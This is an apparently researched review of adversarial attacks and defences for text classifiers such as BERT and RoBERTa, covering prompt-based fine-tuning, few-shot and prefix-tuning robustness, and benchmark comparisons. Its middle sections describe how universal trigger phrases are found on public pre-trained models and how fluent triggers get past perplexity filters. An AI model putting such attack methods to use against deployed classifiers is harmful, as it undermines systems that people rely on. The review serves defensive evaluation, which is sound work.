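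A loosely related result comes from image models. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2023) started with already robust models and compared several ways to adapt them with adversarial training. On Caltech256, a collection of object photographs, the most robust method was to train only the final layer. This fits the idea that careless fine-tuning can destroy useful features, but the method wasn't among the strongest when results were averaged over all the datasets.

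### Does it help to keep the pre-training task?

The second explanation is that the model already learned to fill in blanks during pre-training, so MVP can use that ability more directly. Researchers often give a similar explanation for why prompts work well when labelled examples are scarce. *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding* (2023), for instance, describes prompts as bridging the gap between the pre-training and fine-tuning objectives.

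To test this, Raman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a RoBERTa that had not been pre-trained, so all its weights were random when fine-tuning began. On BoolQ under TextFooler, single-template MVP scored 11.7% and standard fine-tuning scored 14.8%. On AG News, the scores were 12.2% and 13.4%. These differences are within the variation between training runs, so MVP's advantage disappeared.

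This result shows that MVP's advantage depends on pre-training, but not that the matching task is the reason. The random-weights explanation predicts the same result, because an untrained model has no learned features for a random layer to distort. Raman and colleagues note that both explanations fit the result, but still treat it as evidence that the matching task is crucial.

A better test is to compare models that have no random weights but read the answer in different places. MVP reads it at the blank, where the model learned to predict hidden words, while CLSPrompt reads it at the start of the text. With one template, MVP scored 35.9% on BoolQ and 48.6% on AG News, while CLSPrompt scored 36.5% and 47.2%. These differences are too small to mean much, so reading the answer at the blank seems to add little. However, CLSPrompt still uses the pre-trained word-prediction layer, so it keeps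 part of the original task.

*Generative or Discriminative?* (2025) offers indirect support. It compared text classifiers after dropping or replacing words at random. In most settings, the most robust classifier was a generative model trained to recover the original words from masked or noisy text, and the paper suggests that this training was the reason. Practice at filling gaps could plausibly help a model cope with odd words, but random changes are a much milder test than an attack.

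### Do the answer words need to make sense?

A third possibility is that MVP benefits from the meaning of its candidate answers, since the word "sports" is already related to a football report. To test this, Raman and colleagues replaced the class names with people's names, using "jack" and "john" for the two answers on BoolQ and "jack", "john", "ann" and "ruby" for the four topics on AG News.

Replacing the real class names with other words made very little difference. Accuracy under TextFooler fell from 42.9% to 42.1% on BoolQ and from 51.4% to 50.3% on AG News, and clean accuracy fell by about a point on each. With unused slots in RoBERTa's vocabulary, which have no learned meaning, accuracy under attack on BoolQ was 41.2%. With enough labelled examples, the model can learn to use any word as the name of a class.

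These results complicate the random-weights explanation. An unused slot is close to a random vector, and two of them contain 1,536 numbers, as many as ProjectCLS's random final layer. Neither seems to do much harm. If random weights are the problem, the large matrix in RoBERTa's standard classifier probably causes most of it.

MVP scored over 41% even with meaningless answers, while ProjectCLS scored 37.4%. Raman and colleagues attribute the difference to MVP's use of the pre-training task. However, the MVP models in that comparison averaged over four templates, while ProjectCLS classified each text once. MVP with a single template did about as well as ProjectCLS, so averaging alone can explain the difference.

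Having several candidate words per class helps a little. On BoolQ, using four words for each answer, such as "false", "wrong", "incorrect" and "invalid" for one of them, raised accuracy from 42.9% to 46.1%. With only one template, the same change raised it from 35.9% to 37.4%.

### How far the results can be trusted

The attacks in these tests were quite restricted. TextFooler could change at most 10% of the words on SST-2 and BoolQ (two words in a 20-word review) and 30% on AG News. Under these limits, RoBERTa with standard fine-tuning kept 40.2% accuracy on SST-2. In Wang and Lin's benchmark, which ran TextFooler at its default settings, the same kind of model kept only 7.8%. Nobody has shown that MVP's advantage holds against an attack that strong. Xu and colleagues found that FreeLB++ lost most of its protection on long reviews when they removed the limits.

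Raman and colleagues restricted BERT-Attack even more tightly, stopping it after 100 queries to save time. The misspelling attack had a limit of 300. On a passage of more than 100 words, BERT-Attack would use up every query ranking the words before it tried a single replacement. On AG News, the undefended BERT model kept 78.1% accuracy, compared with 10.6% in the attack's original tests, which used more than 200 queries on average. MVP's scores against BERT-Attack are therefore weak evidence of robustness. The tests may also understate robustness, because people who read a sample of the successful attacks gave fewer correct answers than they did on unaltered texts.

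The training settings also differed. MVP processed 8 texts before each update and standard fine-tuning processed 32, so MVP's weights changed four times as often in each pass over the data. This difference may not affect robustness, but Raman and colleagues don't report a test that would rule out an effect.

All of their models had fewer than a billion parameters. They explain that attacking larger ones would be very hard, since each attack already took about a day on one graphics processor.

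There doesn't appear to be a published independent replication of the MVP results, although Raman and colleagues released their code and six trained BoolQ models, including MVP and the standard model. Wang and Lin's 2025 benchmark could have included one, but none of its seven baseline defences uses prompts. The four attacks used to test MVP treat it as an ordinary classifier. It has not been tested against attacks that exploit a model's sensitivity to its prompt, such as those described in *LinkPrompt* (2024).

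## Are models with few training examples or learned prompts robust too?

MVP trains on a full set of labelled texts and updates every weight in the model. But developers often use prompts because they have only a handful of labelled texts or don't want to store a separate copy of a large model for every task.

Few-shot prompt-based fine-tuning addresses the shortage of labels by updating all the weights on perhaps 16 or 64 labelled texts per class. Soft prompt tuning saves storage because it freezes the model and trains only added input vectors, which are all that differ from task to task. Prefix-tuning also freezes the model, but it trains added vectors at every layer. The vectors need not match any word, so nobody can read them as text.

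### Accuracy with 64 examples per class

*Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding* tested few-shot models on AdvGLUE, a fixed test set of adversarial examples for GLUE tasks. The tests covered SST-2 and five sets of text pairs. The model was ALBERT-xxlarge, a relative of BERT with 235 million parameters, and there were three ways of prompting it:

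- LM-BFF adds a template to each text, along with one similar labelled example from each class.
- PET trains a separate model for each of four templates and combines their predictions.
- iPET also uses up to 500 unlabelled texts. Partly trained models label them, and the next round of models trains on the results.

The table gives averages over the six test sets.

| Method | Labelled texts per class | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on AdvGLUE | Performance drop rate |
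|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | Full training set | 91.7% | 59.3% | 35.3% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 64 | 66.2% | 50.9% | 23.1% |
| LM-BFF | 64 | 81.4% | 51.3% | 36.9% |
| PET | 64 | 78.6% | 57.2% | 27.2% |
| iPET | 64 | 80.8% | 58.1% | 28.1% |

The paper uses the drop rate to judge robustness and concludes that LM-BFF is less robust than standard fine-tuning on the full training set, while PET and iPET are more robust. The accuracies don't support the claim about PET and iPET, which both got slightly fewer adversarial texts right than the model trained on the full set. Their drop rates are lower because their accuracy on the original texts was lower. Standard fine-tuning on 64 texts per class has both the lowest drop rate and the lowest accuracy on AdvGLUE.

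Even so, PET and iPET used very few labels and came within about 2 points of a fully trained model, which is a good result. LM-BFF fell 8 points short. It beat standard few-shot fine-tuning by 15 points on clean text but only matched it on adversarial text.

The paper credits PET's advantage over LM-BFF to PET's use of several templates, and iPET's to unlabelled data, but other differences could also have contributed. LM-BFF trained for 1,000 steps and PET for 250, and only LM-BFF put labelled examples next to the text. The iPET models trained on two random samples of 64 texts per class, so they may have had up to twice as many labels.

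### More examples and larger models

Adding labelled examples helped LM-BFF, though not steadily. The table shows this for SST-2 and for MNLI, a sentence-pair task like SNLI.

| Training | SST-2, clean | SST-2, AdvGLUE | MNLI, clean | MNLI, AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM-BFF, 16 per class | 92.6% | 56.5% | 69.1% | 49.1% |
| LM-BFF, 64 per class | 94.0% | 54.1% | 76.7% | 47.1% |
| LM-BFF, 256 per class | 94.7% | 63.1% | 83.2% | 53.6% |
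| Standard, full training set | 95.2% | 66.8% | 89.3% | 51.8% |

With 256 texts per class, LM-BFF did slightly better on adversarial MNLI texts than the fully trained standard model, and it was within 4 points of that model on SST-2. More examples also reduced the drop rate, the relative gap between clean and adversarial accuracy, on SST-2. On MNLI the drop rate rose from 29% with 16 texts per class to 36% with 256, because clean accuracy improved faster, although the paper reports that the gap narrowed on both tasks.

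Larger models did better on adversarial texts. Replacing the smallest ALBERT (12 million parameters) with the largest raised LM-BFF's accuracy from 34.2% to 54.1% on SST-2 and from 32.9% to 47.1% on MNLI. The type of model mattered even more than its size. With 64 texts per class, RoBERTa-large scored 58.8% on adversarial SST-2 texts. BERT-large scored only 29.9%, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes, although it has more parameters than the largest ALBERT.

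### Why the full-data result looks better

MVP beat standard fine-tuning under attack, but LM-BFF lost to it. Much of this difference comes from how much training data the standard model had. Raman and colleagues gave MVP and the standard model the same data, whereas LM-BFF was compared with a standard model that had the full training set, so its result reflects the amount of data as well as the method. When each method had 64 texts per class, LM-BFF tied with standard fine-tuning on average, and PET beat standard fine-tuning by 6 points. PET combines four templates, as MVP does, and MVP's average gain with RoBERTa was about 8 points. The two gains are only loosely comparable, because PET was also 12 points better on clean text.

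The choice of weights to train can't explain the disagreement, since MVP, LM-BFF and PET all update the whole model.

The type of test may matter, because Raman and colleagues searched for new adversarial examples against each model, while AdvGLUE gives every model the same texts. A few-shot model might do well on those texts and still fail against an attacker who searches for that model's mistakes. Neither study ran both kinds of test on the same models, so the size of this effect is unknown. There is more direct evidence for the amount of training data as an explanation. LM-BFF gained 9 points on adversarial SST-2 texts and 6.5 on MNLI when its training set grew from 64 to 256 texts per class.

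### Phrases that mislead a model on any text

TextFooler starts a new search for every text and needs hundreds of queries. A universal trigger, by contrast, is a short phrase that an attacker can insert into many different texts to make a classifier err. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022; not the group that proposed weight perturbation) showed in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* that prompts make such phrases easier to find. Their attacker needs only the public pre-trained model that the developer started from, and searches without querying the finished classifier or knowing its task or training data.

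The search takes ordinary text with one word hidden and looks for a phrase of three or five tokens that makes the pre-trained model least likely to recover that word. A prompt-based classifier also answers by filling a blank, so a phrase that disrupts the original model often disrupts the classifier too. Many of the phrases looked like leftovers from web pages, such as button labels. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model learned false associations from badly cleaned training data.

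They tested the triggers on RoBERTa-large trained on 16 labelled texts per class, or 64 for two harder tasks, detecting fake news and fake reviews. An attack succeeded if any of three phrases changed a correct answer. The best set of triggers averaged a 49.9% success rate across six datasets, compared with about 18% for random words. Results varied widely with the template. Templates with some wording were more robust than templates with only a blank. Raman and colleagues did not find this difference when they tested MVP against TextFooler.

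Triggers designed for conventionally fine-tuned models barely worked. Xu and colleagues searched the original pre-trained model for phrases that most changed the vector at the start of the text, which a standard classifier uses to make its prediction. The average success rate was about 9%, compared with 7% for random words, because fine-tuning had changed that vector so much that the phrases no longer had much effect. Prompt-based fine-tuning stays closer to pre-training. This may be part of the reason MVP resists synonym swaps, but it also lets an attacker search for triggers on the public model.

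More training examples weakened the triggers, so a model with a full training set may be less vulnerable to them. Using a different pre-trained model gave less protection, as triggers found on RoBERTa-large still succeeded about 41% of the time against prompt-based classifiers built on BERT-large.

Xu and colleagues tried a defence that filters out words that don't fit. It deletes any word whose removal lowers the text's perplexity, a measure of how hard the words are for GPT-2 to predict. This cut the success rate of one set of triggers from 62.6% to 14.4% on SST-2 and from 51.1% to 17.9% on a hate-speech dataset. Accuracy on clean text fell by 2.5 and 5 points respectively.

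*LinkPrompt* responded to this kind of filter by searching for triggers that are both effective and fluent. It adds a term to the search that favours tokens that are predictable from the ones before them. The resulting phrases resemble headline fragments. With the best setting for each dataset, they succeeded more than 70% of the time on all six datasets and nearly 100% on three. The phrases are still unrelated to the surrounding text, and human judges found that they lacked naturalness.

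LinkPrompt also tests a perplexity filter. Its five-token triggers still succeeded 54.8% of the time on SST-2 and 48.3% on the hate-speech data, and some of the weaker triggers became more successful after filtering. But this version of the filter seems to have been poor. It lowered clean accuracy by 9.8 points on SST-2 and 15.9 on hate speech, far more than the original filter did, and the older triggers still succeeded 41.6% of the time on SST-2. The results show that filtering is fragile, but a well-tuned filter would probably do better.

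### Frozen models and a second prefix

Prefix-tuning freezes the model, which might seem safer because training can't damage what the model learned from unlabelled text. Yang and Liu (2022), in *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification*, compared it with standard fine-tuning on a medium-sized GPT-2. The prefix takes up about 2 megabytes and the full model 725. The table gives accuracy on SST-2. VIPER replaces characters with look-alikes, SCPN paraphrases whole sentences, and the last column shows accuracy when a trigger is placed in front of every text.

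| Method | Clean | PWWS | VIPER | SCPN | TextBugger | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 93.7% | 24.8% | 4.6% | 30.2% | 17.7% | 23.9% |
| Standard, adversarial training | 93.6% | 48.4% | 33.4% | 48.3% | 44.6% | 14.2% |
| Prefix-tuning | 92.5% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 31.6% | 8.8% | 5.1% |
| Prefix-tuning, adversarial training | 93.7% | 30.5% | 8.2% | 33.1% | 27.5% | 9.0% |
| Prefix-tuning, second prefix | 92.6% | 50.4% | 44.7% | 58.5% | 46.7% | 85.7% |
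| Prefix-tuning, both defences | 93.8% | 57.6% | 43.6% | 60.7% | 57.2% | 91.1% |

Prefix-tuning, which freezes the model's weights, was less robust than standard fine-tuning under four of the five attacks and gained much less from adversarial training. A prefix may have too few trainable parameters to correct the model's behaviour on altered text. Prefixes were also hard to train. When Yang and Liu tried a common variant of adversarial training, one version had 0% accuracy on unaltered text after 20 passes over the data.

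Their own defence, the second prefix in the table, acts when someone submits a text:

1. After normal prefix-tuning, run the training texts through the model and keep the ones it classifies correctly.
2. At the position where the model gives its answer, record each layer's output vector. For each layer, find the few directions along which these vectors vary most.
3. When new texts arrive, add a second prefix to the first and adjust it for 5 or 10 steps, so that the new vectors lie closer to those directions. Then classify the texts.

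The adjustment needs no labels. It minimises

Σⱼ ‖ *H*ⱼ(*I* − *Q*ⱼ) ‖

where *H*ⱼ holds the new texts' vectors at layer *j*, *Q*ⱼ projects a vector onto the recorded directions, and *I* leaves it unchanged. Each term therefore measures the part of the vectors that lies outside the usual directions. The main experiments used only the lowest three layers. Nguyen and Luu's defence also moves a text's vector towards the natural region, but Yang and Liu do it by changing the prefix.

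The defence raised accuracy on SST-2 substantially, especially against triggers, but the defended model still scored between 44.7% and 50.4% under PWWS, VIPER and TextBugger, where guessing would score 50%. If the attacks targeted only the first prefix, a defence that scrambled the model's answers on odd-looking texts could score about as well. To rule this out, the attacks would have to search against the model with its second prefix in place, and Yang and Liu do not specify in their description of the set-up whether they did. On AG News, where guessing would score 25%, accuracy rose from 43.0% to 53.9% under PWWS and hardly changed under VIPER.

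Yang and Liu also tuned the defence's settings for each attack, which a real defender couldn't do. They then tried one group of settings on a mixture of clean and TextBugger texts from SST-2, starting from an adversarially trained prefix. Accuracy was 69.7%, compared with 60.7% without the second prefix and 74.7% with separate settings for each half of the mixture. The defence also slows prediction, taking 6.5 minutes instead of 1.2 to classify the AG News test set.

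### Perturbing the input for stable training

Other work uses similar techniques for a different purpose. In *PTP*, Chen, Huang and Cheng (2023) found that soft prompt tuning gives less consistent results than fine-tuning. On RTE, a sentence-pair task, the variance in accuracy over five runs was 1.45 for prompt tuning and 0.12 for fine-tuning. They traced this to sharp peaks in the loss, where a tiny change to the input can make the loss jump.

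Their method updates the soft prompt on a batch of clean texts and then again on an altered copy. They tried four kinds of alteration: random noise in the embeddings, random masking of words, PGD, and A2T's synonym swaps. PGD raised RoBERTa's accuracy on BoolQ from 84.8% to 86.7%, and random noise raised it to 86.2%. A2T's swaps helped least, raising it only to 85.7%, although they are the only alteration that resembles a real word-substitution attack.

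These accuracies were all measured on clean text. Chen and colleagues say they aimed to improve ordinary performance, not robustness to attack. A smoother loss could plausibly make a model harder to fool, but their results don't test this, so PTP shouldn't count as a defence without further tests.

### Using prompts to create training data

Prompts can also help train a classifier that doesn't use them when it makes predictions. *A Prompting-based Approach for Adversarial Example Generation and Robustness Enhancement* starts with an attack called PAT. To attack a positive film review, PAT hides 15% of its words, puts "It is a bad movie" in front and uses a language model to fill the gaps. The added sentence makes the model more likely to choose words that suit a negative review, while a dictionary check blocks direct antonyms. PAT then removes the sentence and tries the altered review on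 the classifier.

PAT makes 50 versions of each text without querying the classifier. On the MR film reviews, it fooled BERT on 43.0% of the texts that BERT had classified correctly, compared with 48.4% for a restricted version of TextFooler. About half of PAT's successes were on texts where TextFooler had failed, so the two attacks find different weaknesses.

The defence saves time by never producing the altered texts. It feeds the classifier the original text *x* and the prompt *x*ₚ, which still has its gaps and its misleading sentence, and trains the model to give both similar vectors:

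*L* = *αL*ₒ + (1 − *α*) · mean of ‖ *f*(*x*ₚ) − *f*(*x*) ‖²

Here *L*ₒ is the usual classification loss and *f* gives the vector for a whole text. Giving every text the same vector would minimise the second term, so the first term is needed to keep the classes apart. The method resembles the MMD penalty in domain adaptation, but it matches each text with its own altered copy, which avoids pulling attacked positive reviews towards clean negative ones.

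The table shows BERT's accuracy. "Augmentation" means retraining with adversarial examples made from a quarter of the training texts.

| Dataset and test | No defence | Augmentation | Prompt-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR, clean | 89.6% | 88.0% | 89.5% |
| MR, TextFooler | 46.5% | 52.0% | 62.5% |
| MR, PAT | 51.0% | 49.0% | 56.5% |
| IMDB, clean | 93.7% | 91.0% | 92.2% |
| IMDB, TextFooler | 16.5% | 58.0% | 67.0% |
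| IMDB, PAT | 65.0% | 65.5% | 80.5% |
| SNLI, clean | 86.8% | 82.5% | 84.8% |
| SNLI, TextFooler | 26.0% | 39.5% | 50.5% |
| SNLI, PAT | 29.5% | 22.0% | 44.5% |

Prompt-based training did better in every attack test and lost no more than 2 points of clean accuracy. The gains under TextFooler are more convincing because the defence trained on prompts like PAT's, not on TextFooler's synonyms. With only 200 texts per attack test, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the 5.5-point gain on MR under PAT could be due to chance, but the larger gains could not.

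The main weakness of the test is that it used a weakened version of TextFooler, which could choose from only five substitutes per word. With the usual 50, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against undefended models, but the paper reports no results for the defended models at that setting.

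## How are defence benchmarks built, and why do they rank defences differently?

Two defences' scores can't be meaningfully compared if one was tested against five substitutes per word and the other against fifty. Benchmarks therefore test many defences against the same attacks, on the same data and under the same limits. Even so, the two main benchmarks for text classifiers rank defences differently. In Li and colleagues' 2021 benchmark, a form of adversarial training came first. In Wang and Lin's benchmark, published in January 2025, adversarial training barely helped on film reviews, and a small change to the training loss did best by a wide margin.

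### Four limits on the attacker

Li and colleagues found that defence papers set up their attacks too differently for anyone to compare the results. Most had also tried very few attacks. Their benchmark therefore limits every attacker in four ways:

| Limit | AG News | IMDB | How they chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes per word | 50 | 50 | By experiment |
| Share of words changed | 30% | 10% | By experiment |
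| Similarity to the original | At least 0.84 | At least 0.84 | From earlier work |
| Queries | 50 × text length | 50 × text length | By calculation |

To choose the number of substitutes, they ran five attacks on undefended BERT, varying the number while keeping the other limits fixed. Accuracy fell as the number rose, but fell little further beyond 50. Longer lists also contain worse synonyms, so 50 was a reasonable limit.

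However, the experiment shows only that 50 substitutes are enough against undefended BERT. Formento and colleagues' defended model lost about 7 points when the limit rose from 50 to 100, so a limit that hardly weakens an attack on an undefended model can still protect a defended one.

Li and colleagues used the same procedure for the share of changed words. AG News texts average 44 words and IMDB reviews 208, so the attacker may change about 13 words in a typical news item and 20, or about 10%, in a typical review. They say they set this limit because changing many words makes a text less similar to the original, and because defences can hardly resist an attacker who may change every word. The second reason makes sense for a benchmark, which can't rank defences that all score close to zero, but a real attacker has no reason to stop at 10% of the words.

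The query limit is based on how a greedy search works. The attack replaces each word at most once, so with 50 substitutes per word it needs about 50 queries for every word in the text, plus one per word for the ranking. The limit is 2,200 queries for an average AG News text and 10,400 for an average IMDB review, which is almost as many as a greedy attack could ever use. The highest average for any defence was 662 queries on AG News and 2,372 on IMDB.

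The query limit mattered more for the choice of attacks. Li and colleagues also tried a genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimisation (PSO), which search more widely than a greedy attack, but left both out because these methods were slow and did poorly within the limit. With enough queries, such searches usually fool a model more often than greedy attacks do, so the benchmark leaves out some of the stronger attacks.

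They did not try other values for the similarity limit. A stricter limit would rule out more substitutes and should make every model look more robust.

Limits like these can change a score greatly. Under BERT-Attack, undefended BERT scored 27.2% on AG News in this benchmark, 10.6% in the attack's original tests, and 78.1% in the tightly limited tests by Raman and colleagues. The limits may also affect which attack looks stronger. On AG News, BERT-Attack lowered the score slightly more than TextFooler did in the original tests, but less in this benchmark.

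### The 2021 league table

The benchmark covers eleven defences, all using BERT. Defenders may not see the attacker's synonym list, and methods that classify several copies of a text must average the logits rather than take a vote. Two certified defences, SAFER and RanMASK, classify randomly altered copies. SAFER replaces words with synonyms, while RanMASK hides words (90% of them on AG News).

The table gives accuracy under attack, with clean accuracy on AG News for comparison.

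| Defence | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, TextBugger | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, TextBugger | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% | 10.3% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Augmentation | 94.4% | 38.6% | 43.3% | 42.9% | 19.0% | 16.1% | 7.4% |
| MixADA | 94.3% | 37.5% | 36.4% | 39.1% | 19.0% | 11.5% | 7.6% |
| PGD | 94.7% | 24.8% | 26.7% | 39.4% | 26.0% | 18.9% | 21.0% |
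| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 32.9% | 43.9% | 29.4% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| TAVAT | 94.8% | 31.0% | 34.2% | 45.0% | 28.2% | 22.8% | 19.2% |
| InfoBERT | 95.1% | 31.8% | 36.3% | 42.4% | 19.2% | 12.7% | 11.3% |
| DNE | 93.9% | 28.7% | 28.2% | 42.4% | 28.0% | 26.5% | 27.0% |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 37.0% | 32.7% | 19.4% | 14.1% | 11.0% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 41.2% | 39.3% | 39.5% | 40.0% | 38.5% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 45.0% | 49.5% | 22.0% | 18.0% | 36.0% |
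| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 55.9% | 41.8% | 45.3% | 42.9% | 39.9% |

On AG News, FreeLB++ won by 13 points under TextFooler and 11 under TextBugger, but came seventh under BERT-Attack. Most of the methods that beat it did so by margins small enough to be chance. RanMASK's lead of almost 8 points was too large to be chance, but it also lost nearly 3 points of clean accuracy.

On IMDB, FreeLB++ came first under all three attacks. SAFER was only 2.9 points behind under TextBugger and 1.4 behind under BERT-Attack, although Li and colleagues describe FreeLB++'s lead as large throughout. With 1,000 texts per test, neither gap is good evidence that FreeLB++ is better. FreeLB++ is still the more practical choice, because SAFER has to classify 16 copies of every review.

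A defence's rank also depends on the dataset. Under TextFooler, augmentation came second on AG News and joint last on IMDB. Augmentation used advance knowledge of the attack, an advantage that most of the other methods did not have.

Training settings matter just as much. PGD came last on AG News under TextFooler, but it would have come second without the cap on its perturbations. Li and colleagues took each defence's settings from its original paper, except for their own method, FreeLB++, whose settings they chose for robustness. The table therefore compares particular versions of these defences, some of which could have done much better with more tuning.

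### A wider benchmark in 2025

Wang and Lin considered the 2021 benchmark too narrow, because it covered two datasets and only defences from before 2021. Their own differs in most respects:

| | Li and colleagues | Wang and Lin |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | AG News, IMDB | SST-2, MR, MRPC, SciTail, SIQA, CSQA |
| Models | BERT | BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa, BGE-M3 |
| Attacks | TextFooler, TextBugger, BERT-Attack | TextFooler, TextBugger |
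| Limits on the attacker | The four above | The attack library's default settings |
| Texts attacked | 1,000 per dataset | Every test text |
| Steps in adversarial training | Up to 30 | 5 |
| Winner | FreeLB++ | TTSO++ |

The task in SciTail is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using material from science questions. SIQA and CSQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense, with SIQA covering social situations and CSQA covering general knowledge. Their official test sets aren't public, so the attacks used the validation sets. BGE-M3, a newer model that produces vectors for whole texts, has 567 million parameters, about five times as many as BERT.

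Wang and Lin accepted only defences that need no synonym list and work with any model structure. This rule excluded ASCC and DNE. PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT qualified, and so did four methods that make no adversarial examples.

### Defences that only change the loss

These four methods, called regularisation defences, change how training treats the model's confidence, on the theory that overconfident models are easier to fool.

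Ordinary training asks for a probability of 1 for the correct class. Label smoothing asks for slightly less. With *K* classes, the target for class *k* is

(1 − *s*) · *y*ₖ + *s* / *K*

where *y*ₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and *s* is the amount of smoothing. With two classes and *s* = 0.1, the targets are 0.95 and 0.05. The loss is then lowest when the correct class's logit is about 2.9 higher than the other, and a larger gap makes it worse. Without smoothing, a larger gap always lowers the loss. Wang and Lin tried values of *s* from 0.1 to 0.5. They also tested adversarial label smoothing, a variant that takes account of adversarial perturbations.

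Flooding-X stops the training loss from getting too low. The developer picks a "flood level" *b*, and in the standard form of flooding, training minimises

|*L* − *b*| + *b*

instead of the loss *L*. While *L* is above *b*, this makes no difference. If *b* is 0.1 and *L* falls to 0.05, the new loss is 0.15, so the next update pushes *L* back up. Wang and Lin argue that this treats every example alike and can stop the model from learning fine distinctions.

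Raina and colleagues' training-time temperature scaling (TTSO) divides the logits by a high temperature before computing the training loss. Wang and Lin used a temperature of 10. Suppose that in a two-class task the correct class's logit is 4 higher than the other. Ordinary training computes a probability of 0.98 and a loss of 0.02, so the text has little further effect on the weights. Dividing by 10 reduces the difference to 0.4, which lowers the probability to 0.60 and raises the loss to 0.51, so training keeps increasing the difference between the logits.

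Wang and Lin describe both label smoothing and TTSO as remedies for overconfidence, but the two methods affect the logits in opposite ways. To reach a probability of 0.95 in training, a model normally needs a logit gap of about 2.9, but with a temperature of 10 it needs a gap of 29. If the developer removes the temperature after training, the model may assign near-certain probabilities to its predictions on almost every text, so its high scores need a separate check for masking.

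TTSO++ is Wang and Lin's own variant. It sets the temperature separately for each text:

*T* = 10 + 0.5 · *H*(*p*)

*H*(*p*) is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ, which is high when the model is unsure. Their paper says in one place that uncertain texts should get a lower temperature, but the formula and a later explanation both give them a higher one. The adjustment is also tiny, because entropy with two classes is at most 0.69, which keeps the temperature between 10 and 10.35.

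### The 2025 league table

The table gives BERT's accuracy. The last three columns are all under TextFooler.

| Defence | SST-2, clean | SST-2, TextFooler | SST-2, TextBugger | MR | MRPC | SciTail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 6.6% | 28.1% | 3.9% | 2.3% | 44.5% |
| PGD | 92.6% | 8.7% | 34.3% | 12.9% | 9.9% | 50.2% |
| FreeLB | 92.0% | 8.6% | 31.8% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 47.0% |
| TAVAT | 92.6% | 10.7% | 34.3% | 8.3% | 8.7% | 52.2% |
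| Flooding-X | 89.8% | 11.6% | 30.4% | 5.4% | 7.5% | 49.6% |
| Label smoothing | 91.8% | 12.3% | 39.2% | 13.6% | 6.3% | 48.0% |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 91.2% | 15.5% | 39.4% | 11.1% | 6.0% | 50.8% |
| TTSO | 91.7% | 41.6% | 50.9% | 35.3% | 41.6% | 52.0% |
| TTSO++ | 91.8% | 43.3% | 53.3% | 38.1% | 42.5% | 54.5% |

TTSO raised accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler attacks by 35 points without reducing clean accuracy. It did about as well with RoBERTa and BGE-M3, and better with DeBERTa, where it reached 55.0%. Training took at most a tenth longer than normal. Label smoothing added just as little training time but gave much smaller gains.

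Temperature scaling's lead nearly disappears on other tasks. On SciTail, temperature scaling gained about 8 points, slightly less than TAVAT. On SIQA, where Wang and Lin used RoBERTa, accuracy was 58.0% with no defence, 59.2% with TTSO, 62.3% with TAVAT and 63.0% with TTSO++.

The benchmark's commonsense results need checking, though. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with the benchmark, also ran TextFooler on SIQA. Its undefended BERT kept only 3.7% accuracy, compared with 58.0% for RoBERTa in the benchmark. The choice of model is unlikely to explain such a gap, because the benchmark's BERT and RoBERTa were only about a point apart on SST-2 under the same attack. TextFooler also made 42 queries per text in the later paper and 16 in the benchmark. The two papers cite the same earlier study for their method, but they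 probably let the attack change different parts of the question.

TTSO++ beat TTSO by between 0.2 and 4.1 points in all 24 comparisons with BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa on the four datasets in the table. The pattern is too consistent to be luck in the choice of test texts, but a temperature change of at most 3.5% does not obviously explain it. Wang and Lin do not report a test with a fixed temperature slightly above 10, which would show whether adjusting the temperature for each text matters. When they varied the base temperature for TTSO++ with RoBERTa, higher values generally gave a smaller performance drop, though 20 was slightly worse than 10 on SST-2.

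The later paper's results also give an idea of how much scores vary when researchers retrain the same defences. On SST-2 under TextFooler, undefended BERT hardly changed, from 6.6% to 6.3%, but PGD rose from 8.7% to 12.6% and Flooding-X fell from 11.6% to 4.1%, below the undefended model. The training was not identical, because the later paper also tried several batch sizes, but the changes for PGD and Flooding-X are still larger than most of the gaps between the weaker defences in the 2025 table. Only the lead of TTSO and TTSO++ on SST-2, MR and MRPC is clearly larger than these changes.

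### Why does adversarial training lead only one table?

The 2025 benchmark did not include FreeLB++, which partly explains why adversarial training didn't rank first, but not why the other versions of adversarial training helped so little. Both benchmarks tested PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT. Under TextFooler attacks, these raised BERT's accuracy by 6 to 19 points in the 2021 benchmark but by only 2 to 9 points in the 2025 one.

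FreeLB++ beat FreeLB on AG News by searching longer and without a cap, which is direct evidence that training settings matter. Wang and Lin used only 5 steps, the default in TextDefender, the library that Li and colleagues released with their benchmark. The later tests therefore didn't apply the main finding of the 2021 work, that longer searches help. It is only an inference that 30 steps would also help on SST-2. Longer searches also can't explain the larger gains for PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT in 2021, unless their original papers used more than 5 steps.

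Differences in the limits placed on the attacker are the best-supported explanation for why benchmarks rank defences differently. When Xu and colleagues removed the limits in tests on IMDB, FreeLB++ lost most of its protection. The remaining gain of about 7 points is in line with the 2025 results for other adversarial training methods. Nobody appears to have repeated the test on short reviews.

**Dataset.** Wang and colleagues used the same model, training procedure and default attacks on several datasets, so their results can also be compared across datasets. FreeLB raised accuracy under TextFooler from 6.3% to 10.8% on SST-2, and from 25.3% to 44.4% on SUBJ, a task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones. PGD raised accuracy by 22 points on SUBJ and by 16 on SICK, a set of sentence pairs. Ordinary adversarial training can therefore help considerably even against an attacker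 without the 2021 limits, and SST-2 makes it look unusually weak.

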